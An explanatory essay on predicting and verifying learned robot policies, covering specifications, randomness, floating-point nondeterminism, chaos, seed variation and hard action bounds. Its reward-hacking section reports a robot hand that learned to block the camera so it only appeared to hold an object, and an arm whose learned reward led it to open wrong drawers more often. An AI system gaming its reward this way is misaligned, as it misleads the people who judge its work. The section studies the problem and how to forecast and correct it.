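# Can the Behaviour of Learning Robots Be Predicted and Verified in Advance?

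## What does it mean to predict what a learning robot will do?

A learning robot gets at least part of its behaviour from data or practice, whereas a conventional robot follows instructions that an engineer wrote. This difference matters to anyone who must approve the robot before it works near people. An engineer who programs an arm to lift a part, turn ninety degrees and set the part down can read the program and know how the arm will move. A learned controller consists of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody chose any of them for its effect on a particular movement, so its makers have to find out by other means what the robot will and will not do.

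Programmed robots still dominate. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) counts around five million industrial robots in use, and reports that most robots at work today are single-purpose units that repeat one job, such as spray-painting cars. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, calls the older approach explicit modelling. Engineers write down the geometry of the arm and the physics of contact, and a planner works out the movement from these equations. This works well on a factory line but badly in a house, where the simplified equations leave out too much. Learning replaces the equations with an implicit model, a single network that turns camera images into motor commands and usually improves with more data. This makes the robot more flexible, but leaves its makers without a readable description of how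 it chooses its movements.

### An arm that moves cups

A robot arm might carry cups from a counter to a tray while people sit and reach around it. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into what it does next. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) tested four kinds of policy on a desktop arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. About thirty times a second, each policy received two camera images and six joint positions and produced six target joint positions.

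The policy works in a closed loop, in which the arm's movement changes the world, the cameras record the change, and the new images determine the next movement. One error can therefore lead to others. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, it tips the cup, and the policy may never have encountered a tipped cup in training. Although the arm receives thirty commands a second, the loop runs less often, because most current policies output a chunk of actions at once. One of Cowling's policies, a network called ACT, produced 100 actions from a single pair of images, and the arm carried out all of them, which took about 3.3 seconds, before new images had any influence. If somebody reaches for the sugar during that time, the policy cannot respond until the next chunk.

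A rollout is one complete run of the policy on a task. The measured success rate depends on which rollouts are counted as successes. Cowling's task was to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds, and a ball still in the gripper at the end was a failure. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from the judgements of a video-reading model, uses a looser rule, under which a rollout succeeds if the goal condition holds at any moment during it. If the goal is to have a cup standing on a tray, the rollout succeeds under this rule even if the cup stands there for an instant and then falls to the floor.

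A specification removes this sort of ambiguity. It is a precise statement of what the robot must always, never or eventually do. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, define a behaviour as a sequence of states, so that a specification picks out the acceptable sequences. The usual notation, temporal logic, adds words about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". For the cup arm one might write:

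always (a person is within 50 cm → the gripper moves no faster than 0.25 m/s), and eventually, within 30 seconds, (the cup is on the tray)

Another operator, "until", can require the gripper to stay closed on the cup until the cup touches the tray. In the version of the logic for continuous quantities, each rollout also gets a score that measures how far it was from breaking the rule, or how badly it broke it. For example, if the speed limit near a person is 0.25 m/s, a top speed of 0.20 m/s leaves a margin of 0.05 m/s. These numbers are invented, but engineers do write rules in this form, which is much more exact than "be careful with people".

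### Three ways of acquiring behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, a reward signal scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards whatever scored well. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) points out that nobody has to formalise the correct policy beforehand, and that practice commonly begins in simulation, which can supply enough attempts. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to a real robot arm, with tasks such as flipping an egg and putting a flower into a wine bottle. The arm started with a policy that already had some success and received a reward only for finishing the task, and a person took over the controls when it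 went wrong. After an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data, every task reached 30 successes in 30 trials. A reward for finishing the task specifies the result but not the route, so an arm delivering hot coffee would receive the same reward whether it swung the cup across somebody's lap or went round.

Imitation learning starts from demonstrations, which a person usually records by steering the robot remotely. Behaviour cloning, its simplest form, turns the recordings into pairs of observation and expert action, then trains a network to output the expert's action for each observation. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes this as supervised learning without an explicit reward. Cowling's ACT policy succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100. But the network also copies unwanted behaviour in the recordings. Cowling's demonstrations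 opened with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. One type of policy trained on them left the arm still in 106 of 110 rollouts. When Cowling cut the pause and trained again, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150.

The third route begins with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot actions. Its makers train it on recordings from many robots, and a user then fine-tunes it by continuing the training on a small set of examples for a new task or body. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that one of Google DeepMind's models typically adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. In *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation*, Kuramshin, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) adapted such a model to a robot hand in simulation with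 a few dozen demonstrations per task, then improved it by reinforcement learning. The hand was meant to grasp a light bulb and twist it into a socket. Some early versions instead turned the bulb with the palm, a movement nobody had demonstrated or asked for, and these runs counted as successes.

### Turing's ignorant teacher

All three routes can end in a working robot whose makers do not understand how it works. Turing (1950) already treated this as normal for a learning machine. He was answering an objection drawn from Ada Lovelace's remark of 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," Turing replied, and he put this down largely to his own hasty calculations. His more serious point was that a person can know a fact without knowing all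 its consequences. Similarly, the owner of a trained network can inspect every parameter and still have to work out what the robot will do with a cup at the edge of a counter.

Turing's closing pages discuss machines that a teacher trains partly by reward and punishment. He wrote that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but may still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour "to some extent". This fairly describes Cowling's position with the frozen arms. Cutting the pause out of the demonstrations largely stopped the freezing, but two other types of policy trained on the same unedited recordings never froze in 610 rollouts, and Cowling cannot fully explain the difference. So ignorance of the mechanism does not rule out prediction, though Turing's "to some extent" does not specify what the teacher can predict or how firmly.

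### Before training, after it, or during use

Before the cup arm has been trained, predicting its behaviour means predicting what a particular training procedure will produce, given its demonstrations, reward and length. Intermediate results can mislead. Kuramshin and colleagues compared 20 combinations of training recipe and stopping point on each of two tasks, and found that success after imitation did not predict success after the reinforcement learning that followed. On one of the tasks, pressing the button of a coffee machine, the two were negatively correlated.

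Once training has ended and the parameters no longer change, the task is to predict the behaviour of a frozen policy. Engineers can copy, test and analyse a frozen policy, and most of the evidence about learned robots concerns policies of this kind. But a frozen policy can still give different results when a test is repeated. Cowling ran twelve pairs of tests, each pair with one policy and the same ten arrangements of the balls, and 40 of the 120 outcomes changed between success and failure. About 44 would have changed if the outcomes had been drawn independently at the same average success rates.

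Some published figures make it easy to confuse a training method with the policy it produces. In simulation, *SOLE-R1* runs each training three times with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices, and reports the mean success rate. That mean describes the training method, but a hospital that buys a robot gets a single policy, which may perform better or worse than the mean.

A robot may also keep learning while in use, in which case there is no single policy to predict. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) describes a training cycle meant to resemble a fleet of robots at work. The policy stays frozen while it collects rollouts on many tasks, then an algorithm updates it from the pooled experience before the cycle repeats. With enough variety in the training tasks, the updates also improved performance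 on tasks the robot had not practised, so practice with plates, for example, can change how a robot handles cups. Turing asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules describe it completely. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily. Similarly, a robot's learning algorithm can stay fixed while its policy changes, so a forecast for next year has to cover every policy the algorithm might produce.

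### How much a prediction claims

The most ambitious kind of prediction gives the exact movement, for example where the gripper will be, to the millimetre, 2.4 seconds after the start. Such predictions are routine for a programmed arm on a cleared factory floor. For the cup arm, they would require knowing the camera images in advance, pixel by pixel, along with the friction of the cup and the movements of everyone at the table. Even that would not be enough for many VLA models, because they compute each chunk from both the observation and a new sample of random noise.

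A prediction about an average is much weaker. The arm can average 17 seconds per cup even if one cup in fifty takes a minute. An average does limit extremes a little. If the arm spills one millilitre per run on average, it can spill 100 millilitres or more in at most one run in a hundred, because more such runs would push the average above one millilitre. But nobody can tell from the average which runs those are, or whether a child was sitting there.

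A probability describes a particular event under stated conditions, such as a rollout meeting the whole specification with given lighting, cups and people present. High probabilities reassure people more than they should. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. To average one mistake a day, it would need to act as intended 99.99% of the time. If mistakes are independent and carrying a cup takes 20 movements, the 99% robot carries only about 82% of cups without a mistake. Testing may not reveal a 1% failure rate either, since a policy that fails once in a hundred runs would still succeed in 30 out of 30 trials about three times in four.

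How much the 100 mistakes matter depends on how bad a mistake can get. The robot might put a cup down two centimetres off its mark, or it might injure somebody by putting the cup down on their hand. A worst-case bound addresses severity directly, because it covers every behaviour that is possible under stated assumptions, however rare.

The cup arm can have such a bound even if nobody can predict its path. Suppose that a device separate from the policy keeps every part of the arm, and the cup in it, below 0.25 m/s, and brakes as soon as a sensor detects a person within 30 cm. Suppose also that the arm stops within 0.2 seconds of detection, and that people move towards it at no more than 1 m/s. In that time the arm moves at most 5 cm and the person at most 20 cm, so at least 5 cm remain between them when the arm stops. The arm therefore never touches anyone while it is moving. This calculation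 doesn't depend on the policy, so the result holds even if the policy is badly trained or takes a different route each time.

The guarantee holds only while its assumptions do. If someone stumbles towards the table at 2 m/s, the gap can shrink by up to 45 cm in the same 0.2 seconds, and the guarantee no longer applies. It never covered coffee that spills when the arm brakes. A bound on contact also does not show that the robot is useful. In 282 of Cowling's 1,340 rollouts the arm never set off, which satisfies every rule about speed and distance. The specification for the cup arm therefore needs its "eventually" requirement as well as its "always" requirement.

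A robot is not safe just because its exact movements are predictable. A programmed arm without sensors follows the same path every time, even when someone's head is in the way. Behaviour can also be unpredictable in detail but stay within known limits. Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Yet his description was enough to predict that every reply would have sixteen figures and arrive within two seconds.

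## Does the same trained robot do the same thing twice?

A robot with a frozen policy can behave differently each time it faces the same task, even though the policy is a fixed set of numbers. In Cowling's repeat tests, the number of successes in ten runs differed by two on average. Some of this variation is probably deliberate, since many policies draw random numbers when they compute an action. The rest can come from rounding in the computer, delays, and changes in the robot and the room.

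### Randomness by design

A deterministic policy gives exactly one action for each observation. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to possible actions, and software draws one at random. In the simplest case, the network outputs an average and a spread for each joint, and the software draws the joint's movement from the corresponding bell curve. Random draws help in reinforcement learning because an arm that always repeated its current best guess would rarely find a better one. After training, engineers can switch off the draws and use the average.

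Averaging doesn't suit every task. Suppose half the demonstrations move a cup past the left side of a teapot and half past the right. The average of these movements goes straight into the teapot. Diffusion and flow-matching policies avoid this problem by starting from random noise and turning it into one complete movement. π0.5, a widely used VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, does this in ten steps. If x is the list of numbers that will become the next chunk of actions, o is the observation, and v is the direction of change that the network computes, each step is

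x ← x + 0.1 · v(x, o, s)

where s records how far the process has got. At the start x is pure noise, and after the tenth step it is a movement. From identical images, one sample of noise may lead past the left of the teapot and another past the right.

The random draw can decide whether the task succeeds. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), small differences in how a VLA-controlled gripper lines up with an object can make the same test pass once and fail the next time. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), a diffusion policy succeeded 31% of the time with a single draw and 48% of the time when the best of several draws counted. Some of its failures therefore came from unlucky draws on tasks it could do.

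Engineers can remove this source of variation by fixing the seed or reusing one noise sample every time. That makes the policy deterministic but not necessarily better. In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) ran the same π0.5 file on two pieces of software. On a set of altered tasks, the success rate was 3.7 points lower on the one that reused a single noise sample. About half of that gap is consistent with the reuse, though they describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

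### Rounding and batch size

Even with fixed noise, the arithmetic can vary. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A large network adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and the graphics processor (GPU) that runs it splits these sums among many small cores. A different split can change the order of addition, and with it the last digits of the result.

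Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured the effect by giving a language model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", a thousand times. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, was set to zero, so the model always took the most probable option. It still produced 80 different texts. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens, which are words or parts of words. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

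Thinking Machines Lab found that the outputs differed because of batch size. A server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU divides its sums. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the changes look random to them. The lab also found that a common explanation, that the GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, plays no part here, since the system gives exactly the same output for exactly the same set of requests. With code that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all thousand texts were identical, but such code is slower. In a separate test, the standard code took 26 seconds and the faster of two deterministic versions took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version.

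A robot that runs its policy on board, on one set of images at a time, has a constant batch size and need not have this problem, but a fleet of robots sharing a server could. Changing the hardware can also matter. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that language models' answers depend on the number and version of the GPUs. Bukhari and colleagues ran identical robot policy files on three types of GPU, using the same simulated tasks. Success or failure matched in 90–99% of runs, and overall success rates hardly changed. The uncompressed π0.5, for example, succeeded on 87.3%, 86.5% and 87.3% of 252 altered tasks. The comparison does not separate rounding from other possible causes of the differences.

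Simulators can also add variation. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reran an unchanged policy with the same seeds, and successes on one simulated task fell from 14 of 16 to 8 of 16. An audit in a companion study found that even the first camera images differed between supposedly identical runs. Nobody has isolated the cause, though nondeterministic simulation on the GPU is one possibility. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran published policies with their published seeds. On three simulated household tasks, the scores differed from the reported ones by more than 27%, possibly because the simulator drew light and shadow slightly differently each time.

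### Delays

People and objects keep moving while a policy computes its next chunk. Cowling's arm paused for about 0.01 seconds at each new chunk under ACT and 0.17 seconds under π0.5. Computing times also vary, so the delay is not exactly repeatable. *vla.cpp* (2026), a paper on software for running VLA models, gives a median of 357 milliseconds per chunk for one set-up, with one chunk in twenty taking more than 383. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels almost 3 cm in those extra 26 milliseconds, so two runs that begin identically can respond to different positions of the hand.

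The number of actions the robot carries out before it looks again matters more. In the same paper, a policy succeeded in 98% of trials when it carried out 16 actions between observations and in 38% when it carried out 50. This number is a setting, so it stays the same from run to run, but two laboratories can easily run the same frozen policy with different values. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) reports 391 successes in 400 trials for π0.5 with the documented command, and 365 in 400 with the longer chunks specified in the model's configuration file. No value suits every policy, and looking more often lowered the success rate of X-VLA, another VLA model, by 24.9 points.

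Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* that a success rate describes a model under particular test conditions. In one of their simulated tasks, X-VLA succeeded from every starting state they tried, but failed from every one after they moved the target object by 8 cm. Another VLA model could do the task at most of the new positions they used, so the move had not made the task impossible.

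### Light, wear and battery charge

With a physical robot, nobody can restore the starting state exactly. Camera sensors are noisy, so two photographs of a motionless cup have different pixel values. Gears loosen and gripper pads wear smooth. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots, warns that small differences in lighting, wear or the placement of objects can make a task considerably harder or easier.

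Cowling tested ten policies in both dim and bright light. Bright light clearly helped the five diffusion policies to start. They set off in 16 of 50 runs, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. It did not obviously help the other five, which were versions of a small VLA model called SmolVLA. These set off slightly more often in bright light but succeeded less often, in 10 of 50 runs compared with 15 in dim light, and that difference in success is small enough to be chance.

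### Google's foam dice

In *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics*, Bose and Kuang (2021) tracked such changes in two robots at Google, which moved identical foam dice from one bin to another about 33,000 times in more than five months. The team kept the software and the learned model the same and changed nothing else on purpose. Bose and Kuang used the success rate of the last two weeks as a baseline. For each period, they calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values, for the difference from that baseline.

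If the robots had performed equally well all along, nearly all of these intervals would have included zero. Only one did. Weeks 13 and 14 looked best and weeks 9 and 10 worst. Anyone who had installed a new policy at the start of week 13 would probably have credited it with the improvement. Bose and Kuang mention several things that change even in a laboratory: bumps, wear, lighting, and battery charge, which affects motor torque. Their experiment does not show which of these was responsible. More trials would have narrowed the intervals and made the differences clearer.

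They then assigned the same trials at random to the same number of groups, rather than grouping them by period, and the intervals now included zero. Random assignment spread any effects of wear or changing light evenly over the groups, but it could not remove them, because the second analysis used no new trials. Suppose that robots succeed 90% of the time in a good fortnight and 80% in a bad one. If the trials are grouped by fortnight, the groups differ by ten points. If they are shuffled first, each group gets about as many trials from the good fortnight as from the bad one, and both groups come out near 85%.

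The same method gives a fair comparison of two policies. A laboratory runs both during the same weeks and picks one at random for each trial, so that worn grippers and weak batteries affect both alike. Bose and Kuang accept that this means keeping the old policy running alongside the new one. The comparison shows which policy is better and by how much. But somebody buying a robot wants to know next month's success rate, which the comparison does not give because that rate also depends on the state of the robot and the room at the time.

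### Steady averages

Newer tests suggest that average results repeat quite well when researchers standardise the conditions. *RoboDojo* (2026) tested three policies in three rounds of the same 18 real-world tasks. The overall results were stable, but results on some individual tasks varied much more, particularly tasks with several stages or a lot of contact. However, three rounds are not many for detecting slow drift of the kind Google found.

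*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested four policies on a second copy of its test bench, built at another site. On ten tasks of a familiar kind, the policies succeeded in 22%, 28%, 32% and 54% of runs, compared with 21%, 29%, 32% and 53% on the original bench. With only 50 runs per policy at the new site, chance could easily have produced wider gaps, so the close match was probably partly luck.

A policy's average success rate can be steady even when its single runs vary widely. *PINT* (2026) reports three simulated tests of one frozen policy, each with a different seed and 5,000 rollouts, with success rates of 68.34%, 68.66% and 68.90%. A weighted coin would give similarly steady rates, although nobody can predict any single flip. If a coin lands heads with probability p, the typical error of the observed rate after n flips is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.7 percentage points for p = 0.686 and n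 = 5,000. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) treats a policy's performance as a probability distribution, and any measured success rate as a noisy estimate of its mean.

### How fast a small difference grows

Most of the disturbances described so far are tiny to begin with. Whether they matter depends on what the closed loop does to them. If the gripper starts 0.1 mm too far to the left and the policy keeps steering towards the cup, the error may disappear. In other situations the error leads to a slightly different action, which leads to a larger error. While the difference between two runs is still small, it often grows or shrinks roughly as

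d(t) = d(0) · exp(λt)

where d(0) is the difference at the start, d(t) is the difference after time t, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. If λ is negative, the two runs converge. If it is positive, they separate, and mathematicians call the system chaotic if the runs also stay within a limited region.

If λ = 1 per second, two runs that start 0.1 mm apart will be 10 cm apart after ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 seconds, the time the difference takes to grow a thousandfold. If engineers measure the starting position ten times more accurately, to 0.01 mm, the difference reaches 10 cm after 9.2 seconds, only 2.3 seconds later. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 2.3 seconds. To predict the position to within 10 cm a minute ahead, they would need to know the starting position to far less than the width of an atom.

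Contact can magnify small differences even more, and the formula does not describe this effect. If a fingertip lands 0.1 mm further out in one run than in another, it may slip off the rim of the cup, leaving the robot holding the cup in only one of the two runs.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured Lyapunov exponents for trained policies on seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a two-legged figure walk. They trained the policies with three reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. The simulations were deterministic, so any divergence had to come from differences in the starting state. To estimate the exponents, they shifted a starting state by 0.0001 units and followed the effect for 1,000 simulation steps. Every ten steps they recorded how much the difference had grown and scaled it back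 down to keep it small enough for the formula to apply.

On the three simplest tasks, the SAC and TD3 policies had negative exponents, so small differences died out, whereas the Dreamer V3 policies were mildly chaotic. On the four tasks with a walking or running body, all three algorithms produced chaotic behaviour. When nothing controlled the bodies, the exponent was zero, so the chaos came from the policies' control. In one example with SAC, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made the runs differ significantly after 50 steps.

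These exponents are per simulation step. Dreamer V3's exponent for walking was 0.1614, so a small difference in the starting state grows tenfold in about 14 steps. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely therefore extends the prediction by about 14 steps in a run of 1,000.

Young and Pugeault also tried to reduce the chaos through training. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its world and uses it to predict possible futures, and they added a penalty for the spread between predicted futures that start from the same state. On the task of standing still, the exponent fell from 0.1688 to 0.0654, while the average reward fell only from 973.0 to 961.6. For walking, the exponent fell only to 0.1405, and on one task it rose. These results come from small networks in simulation, so the figures do not carry over to a VLA model on a real arm. But they show that a learned controller can be hard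 to predict even when nothing about it is random.

### Replay and foresight

In a deterministic system, the same complete starting state always leads to the same run, so exact replay is possible. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a simulated benchmark, repeated 293 runs without changing anything. Of these, 283 matched the originals to the last bit, and 290 had the same outcome on every instruction. The ten that diverged did so after an extra collision check, and they matched once the researchers left that check out.

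Replay may still require the same kind of processor. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) excluded replays across different processor designs because these failed to reproduce the original movements exactly. In *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same code and seeds produced a collision figure of 1.604167 twice on one type of processor and 2.000000 twice on another. The simulated agents were still learning, though, which gives rounding differences more opportunity to grow than a frozen policy would. For comparisons between laboratories, *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) requires only that a repeated test follow the same protocol and give results within the range that chance allows, not that the results be identical bit for bit.

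With a physical robot, engineers can feed the recorded images and noise back into the policy and check that it computes the same actions, but they cannot exactly recreate the physical conditions in the room. The check may still be useful evidence after an accident.

Prediction is harder, because it requires knowing the starting state accurately before the run. With Dreamer V3's exponent for walking, an error grows about ten-million-fold in 100 steps. Predicting the walker's state to within 0.1 units that far ahead would therefore require knowing its starting state to within about 0.00000001 units. No realistic sensor is that precise, so the run can be impossible to predict even if it is exactly repeatable.

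Chaotic behaviour can still stay within limits. Dreamer V3 had its largest exponent on the standing task, yet its policy earned an average reward of 973.0 out of a possible 1,000. The exact position of the limbs was unpredictable, but the figure was very likely to be standing. Chaos can also affect the result. When Young and Pugeault made tiny changes to the starting state of an SAC walker, its total reward varied widely.

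A firm bound is also possible when the robot's choices are random. The cup arm might use a new sample of noise to choose where on the tray to put each cup. Software could then move any chosen point more than 2 cm from the centre of the tray to the nearest point exactly 2 cm from the centre. If the arm places cups within 0.5 cm of where it aims, every cup it puts down will land within 2.5 cm of the centre, whatever the sample of noise.

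## Can the outcome of training be fixed or bounded before it starts?

Training searches for a policy that scores well on a stated goal, such as staying close to an operator's actions. Many policies can score about equally well, so the choice of demonstrations, reward and algorithm does not determine how the robot will behave. Engineers can narrow the range of possible policies before training starts, but most available methods limit only part of the robot's behaviour, or limit it only on average.

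### Equal scores, different robots

If a laboratory trains the cup arm twice on the same demonstrations and changes only the random seed, the two policies may copy the demonstrations equally well but handle an unfamiliar cup differently. The seed can set the network's initial parameters, the order of the demonstrations during training, and the noise that some methods add.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces this observation to the statistician Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that many good models can reach similar error rates. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film about conflicting testimony. In 2018 Henderson and colleagues showed that differences between random seeds can distort conclusions about reinforcement learning algorithms. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues used the term underspecification for cases in which several models meet the training goal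 and pass the usual tests equally well but behave differently in use.

On Cowling's arm, for example, four versions of SmolVLA trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts. Chance alone would rarely produce such a spread. Once the arm had started, the four versions succeeded at similar rates, so the seed seems to have mainly affected whether the arm moved at all.

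An ordinary check would not have revealed this. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared each policy's actions with the operator's on 25 demonstrations held out from training. The errors of the four SmolVLA versions differed by only about 1%. The operator eventually moved in every demonstration, so the test could not include an arm that stays at rest. The type of policy with the lowest error in the study succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts, though its error was lower partly because it was scored over a shorter stretch of time.

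Seeds do not always matter this much. Cowling found no detectable difference between π0.5 models, with 98 successes in 150 rollouts for one seed and 32 in 50 for another. *HIVE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of image-processing networks for robots, trained with three seeds for each of four networks. The standard deviation of average success over twelve simulated tasks was only 0.18 to 1.74 percentage points across seeds. *WorldToken* (2026) compared two seeds in each of 25 configurations. The typical gap was 1.74% of the average success rate, but the largest was 24.78%, which would be about ten percentage points at an average of 40%.

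Policies with similar success rates can also use different methods. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some random seeds produced policies that turned a peg the right way round by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This worked in simulation but was prone to fail on the physical robot, where it required precise timing. The researchers therefore trained several policies, added noise to their actions in simulation and kept the one that still succeeded most often. Success under this noise correlated well with performance on the real robot, but the test selects among finished policies, so it does not determine in advance what training will produce.

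Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found policies that visited the same states and chose the same actions while relying on different features of their input. Similarly, if every test cup were white, a robot arm that recognises cups by shape might behave identically in every test to one that recognises them by colour. The two would behave differently when given a blue cup.

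The choice of training method can reduce how much the outcome varies between random seeds. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) tested three seeds per method on a physical humanoid with extra weight on soft ground. One established method gave erratic results that varied by seed, while the paper's own method, which disturbs the joint torques during simulated training, produced steady walking with all three. Consistency alone is not enough, since the policies from another method collapsed with every seed.

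### Opening the wrong drawer

A policy can earn a high reward without doing what its designers intended, a problem called reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 example in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The algorithm learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it.

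Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, documented a case that is harder to notice. They trained an arm in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that looks at eight images from a rollout and estimates the probability of success. They then ran the policies on a physical arm, a Franka Research 3, for 120 trials in each condition:

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened a wrong drawer |
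|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| After training with Robometer's reward | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| After training with the simulator's own record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training with Robometer's reward nearly tripled openings of the wrong drawer, but the success rate also rose, so a laboratory that tracked only success would have seen an improvement. The usual check on the reward model also looked fine, because Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, this fell to about 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures were much easier to recognise.

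The mathematics of the training explains why both outcomes increased. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving far from the initial policy. If all rollouts with the same outcome receive the same score r, the best policy under such a penalty gives each outcome the probability

p_new ∝ p_old · exp(r/τ)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty and the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the initial policy opens the right drawer 10% of the time, with a score of 0.8, and a wrong drawer 10% of the time, with a score of 0.7. The other 80% of rollouts achieve nothing and score 0.1. With τ = 0.5, the right drawer rises to about 26% and the wrong one to about 22%. The wrong drawer scores less than the right one, but much more than the failures it replaces.

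This calculation needs only rollouts of the initial policy, so it can be used as a forecast. In a second task, cube stacking, Luo and colleagues predicted before training which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. The same calculation gave the right prediction in all nine studies they tried. It is one of the few successful forecasts of what training will do to a robot, though someone must first think of the failure and be able to recognise it in the rollouts.

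Luo and colleagues corrected the drawer reward by redrawing the images with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, then scoring them again, so that opening a wrong drawer no longer counted as progress. On the physical arm, training with this reward gave a success rate of 18.3% and a wrong-opening rate of 10.8%.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot rollouts, says the general question of how far a policy can be trained against a learned judge is largely unexplored in robotics. It proposes scoring each policy again with a panel of judges not used in its training. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Luo and colleagues also trained policies with another reward model, RoboReward-8B, and wrong openings in simulation rose by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 10.9 for Robometer.

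### Limiting the possible actions

The most direct bound makes some actions impossible for the policy to express. Suppose the cup arm's network outputs an unrestricted number z, and fixed software turns it into a commanded speed:

v = 0.25 · tanh(z) metres per second

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the commanded speed never exceeds 0.25 m/s in either direction, whatever the training produces. But a slow arm can still push a cup off the table, and the bound applies only to the commanded speed, which a badly tuned motor may overshoot.

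Other limits depend on the robot's current state. Many arms use a controller that behaves like a spring, so the force on an obstacle is roughly the stiffness multiplied by the distance between the commanded and actual positions. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and a limit of 10 newtons, the commanded position must stay within 2 cm of the actual one. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi and colleagues, 2026) computes such a permitted set from the controller's state at every step and projects the proposed action onto it. If the policy outputs a position 5 cm beyond the obstacle's surface, the arm in this example receives a target 2 cm beyond it. The correction comes from a formula, so it needs no search and no learned model of the constraint. Shields also restrict actions to a permitted set, but they do so from outside the policy.

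Limits on position are harder to enforce because a moving arm needs distance to stop. By the time the gripper reaches the edge of the table, it may be too late for any permitted action to keep it from going over. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) addresses this by requiring the policy network to be affine in a region near the unsafe states, meaning that each output is a constant plus fixed multiples of the inputs. Over a region with flat sides, an affine function takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so a limit that holds at the corners holds everywhere inside. The system then loses its momentum towards the unsafe states as it crosses the region.

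The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and does not need the equations of the system. However, the proof covers only deterministic systems and constraints with a straight boundary, and the demonstrations used a simulated pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing. A camera-driven robot arm working among people is much less predictable than either of these.

### Constraints during training

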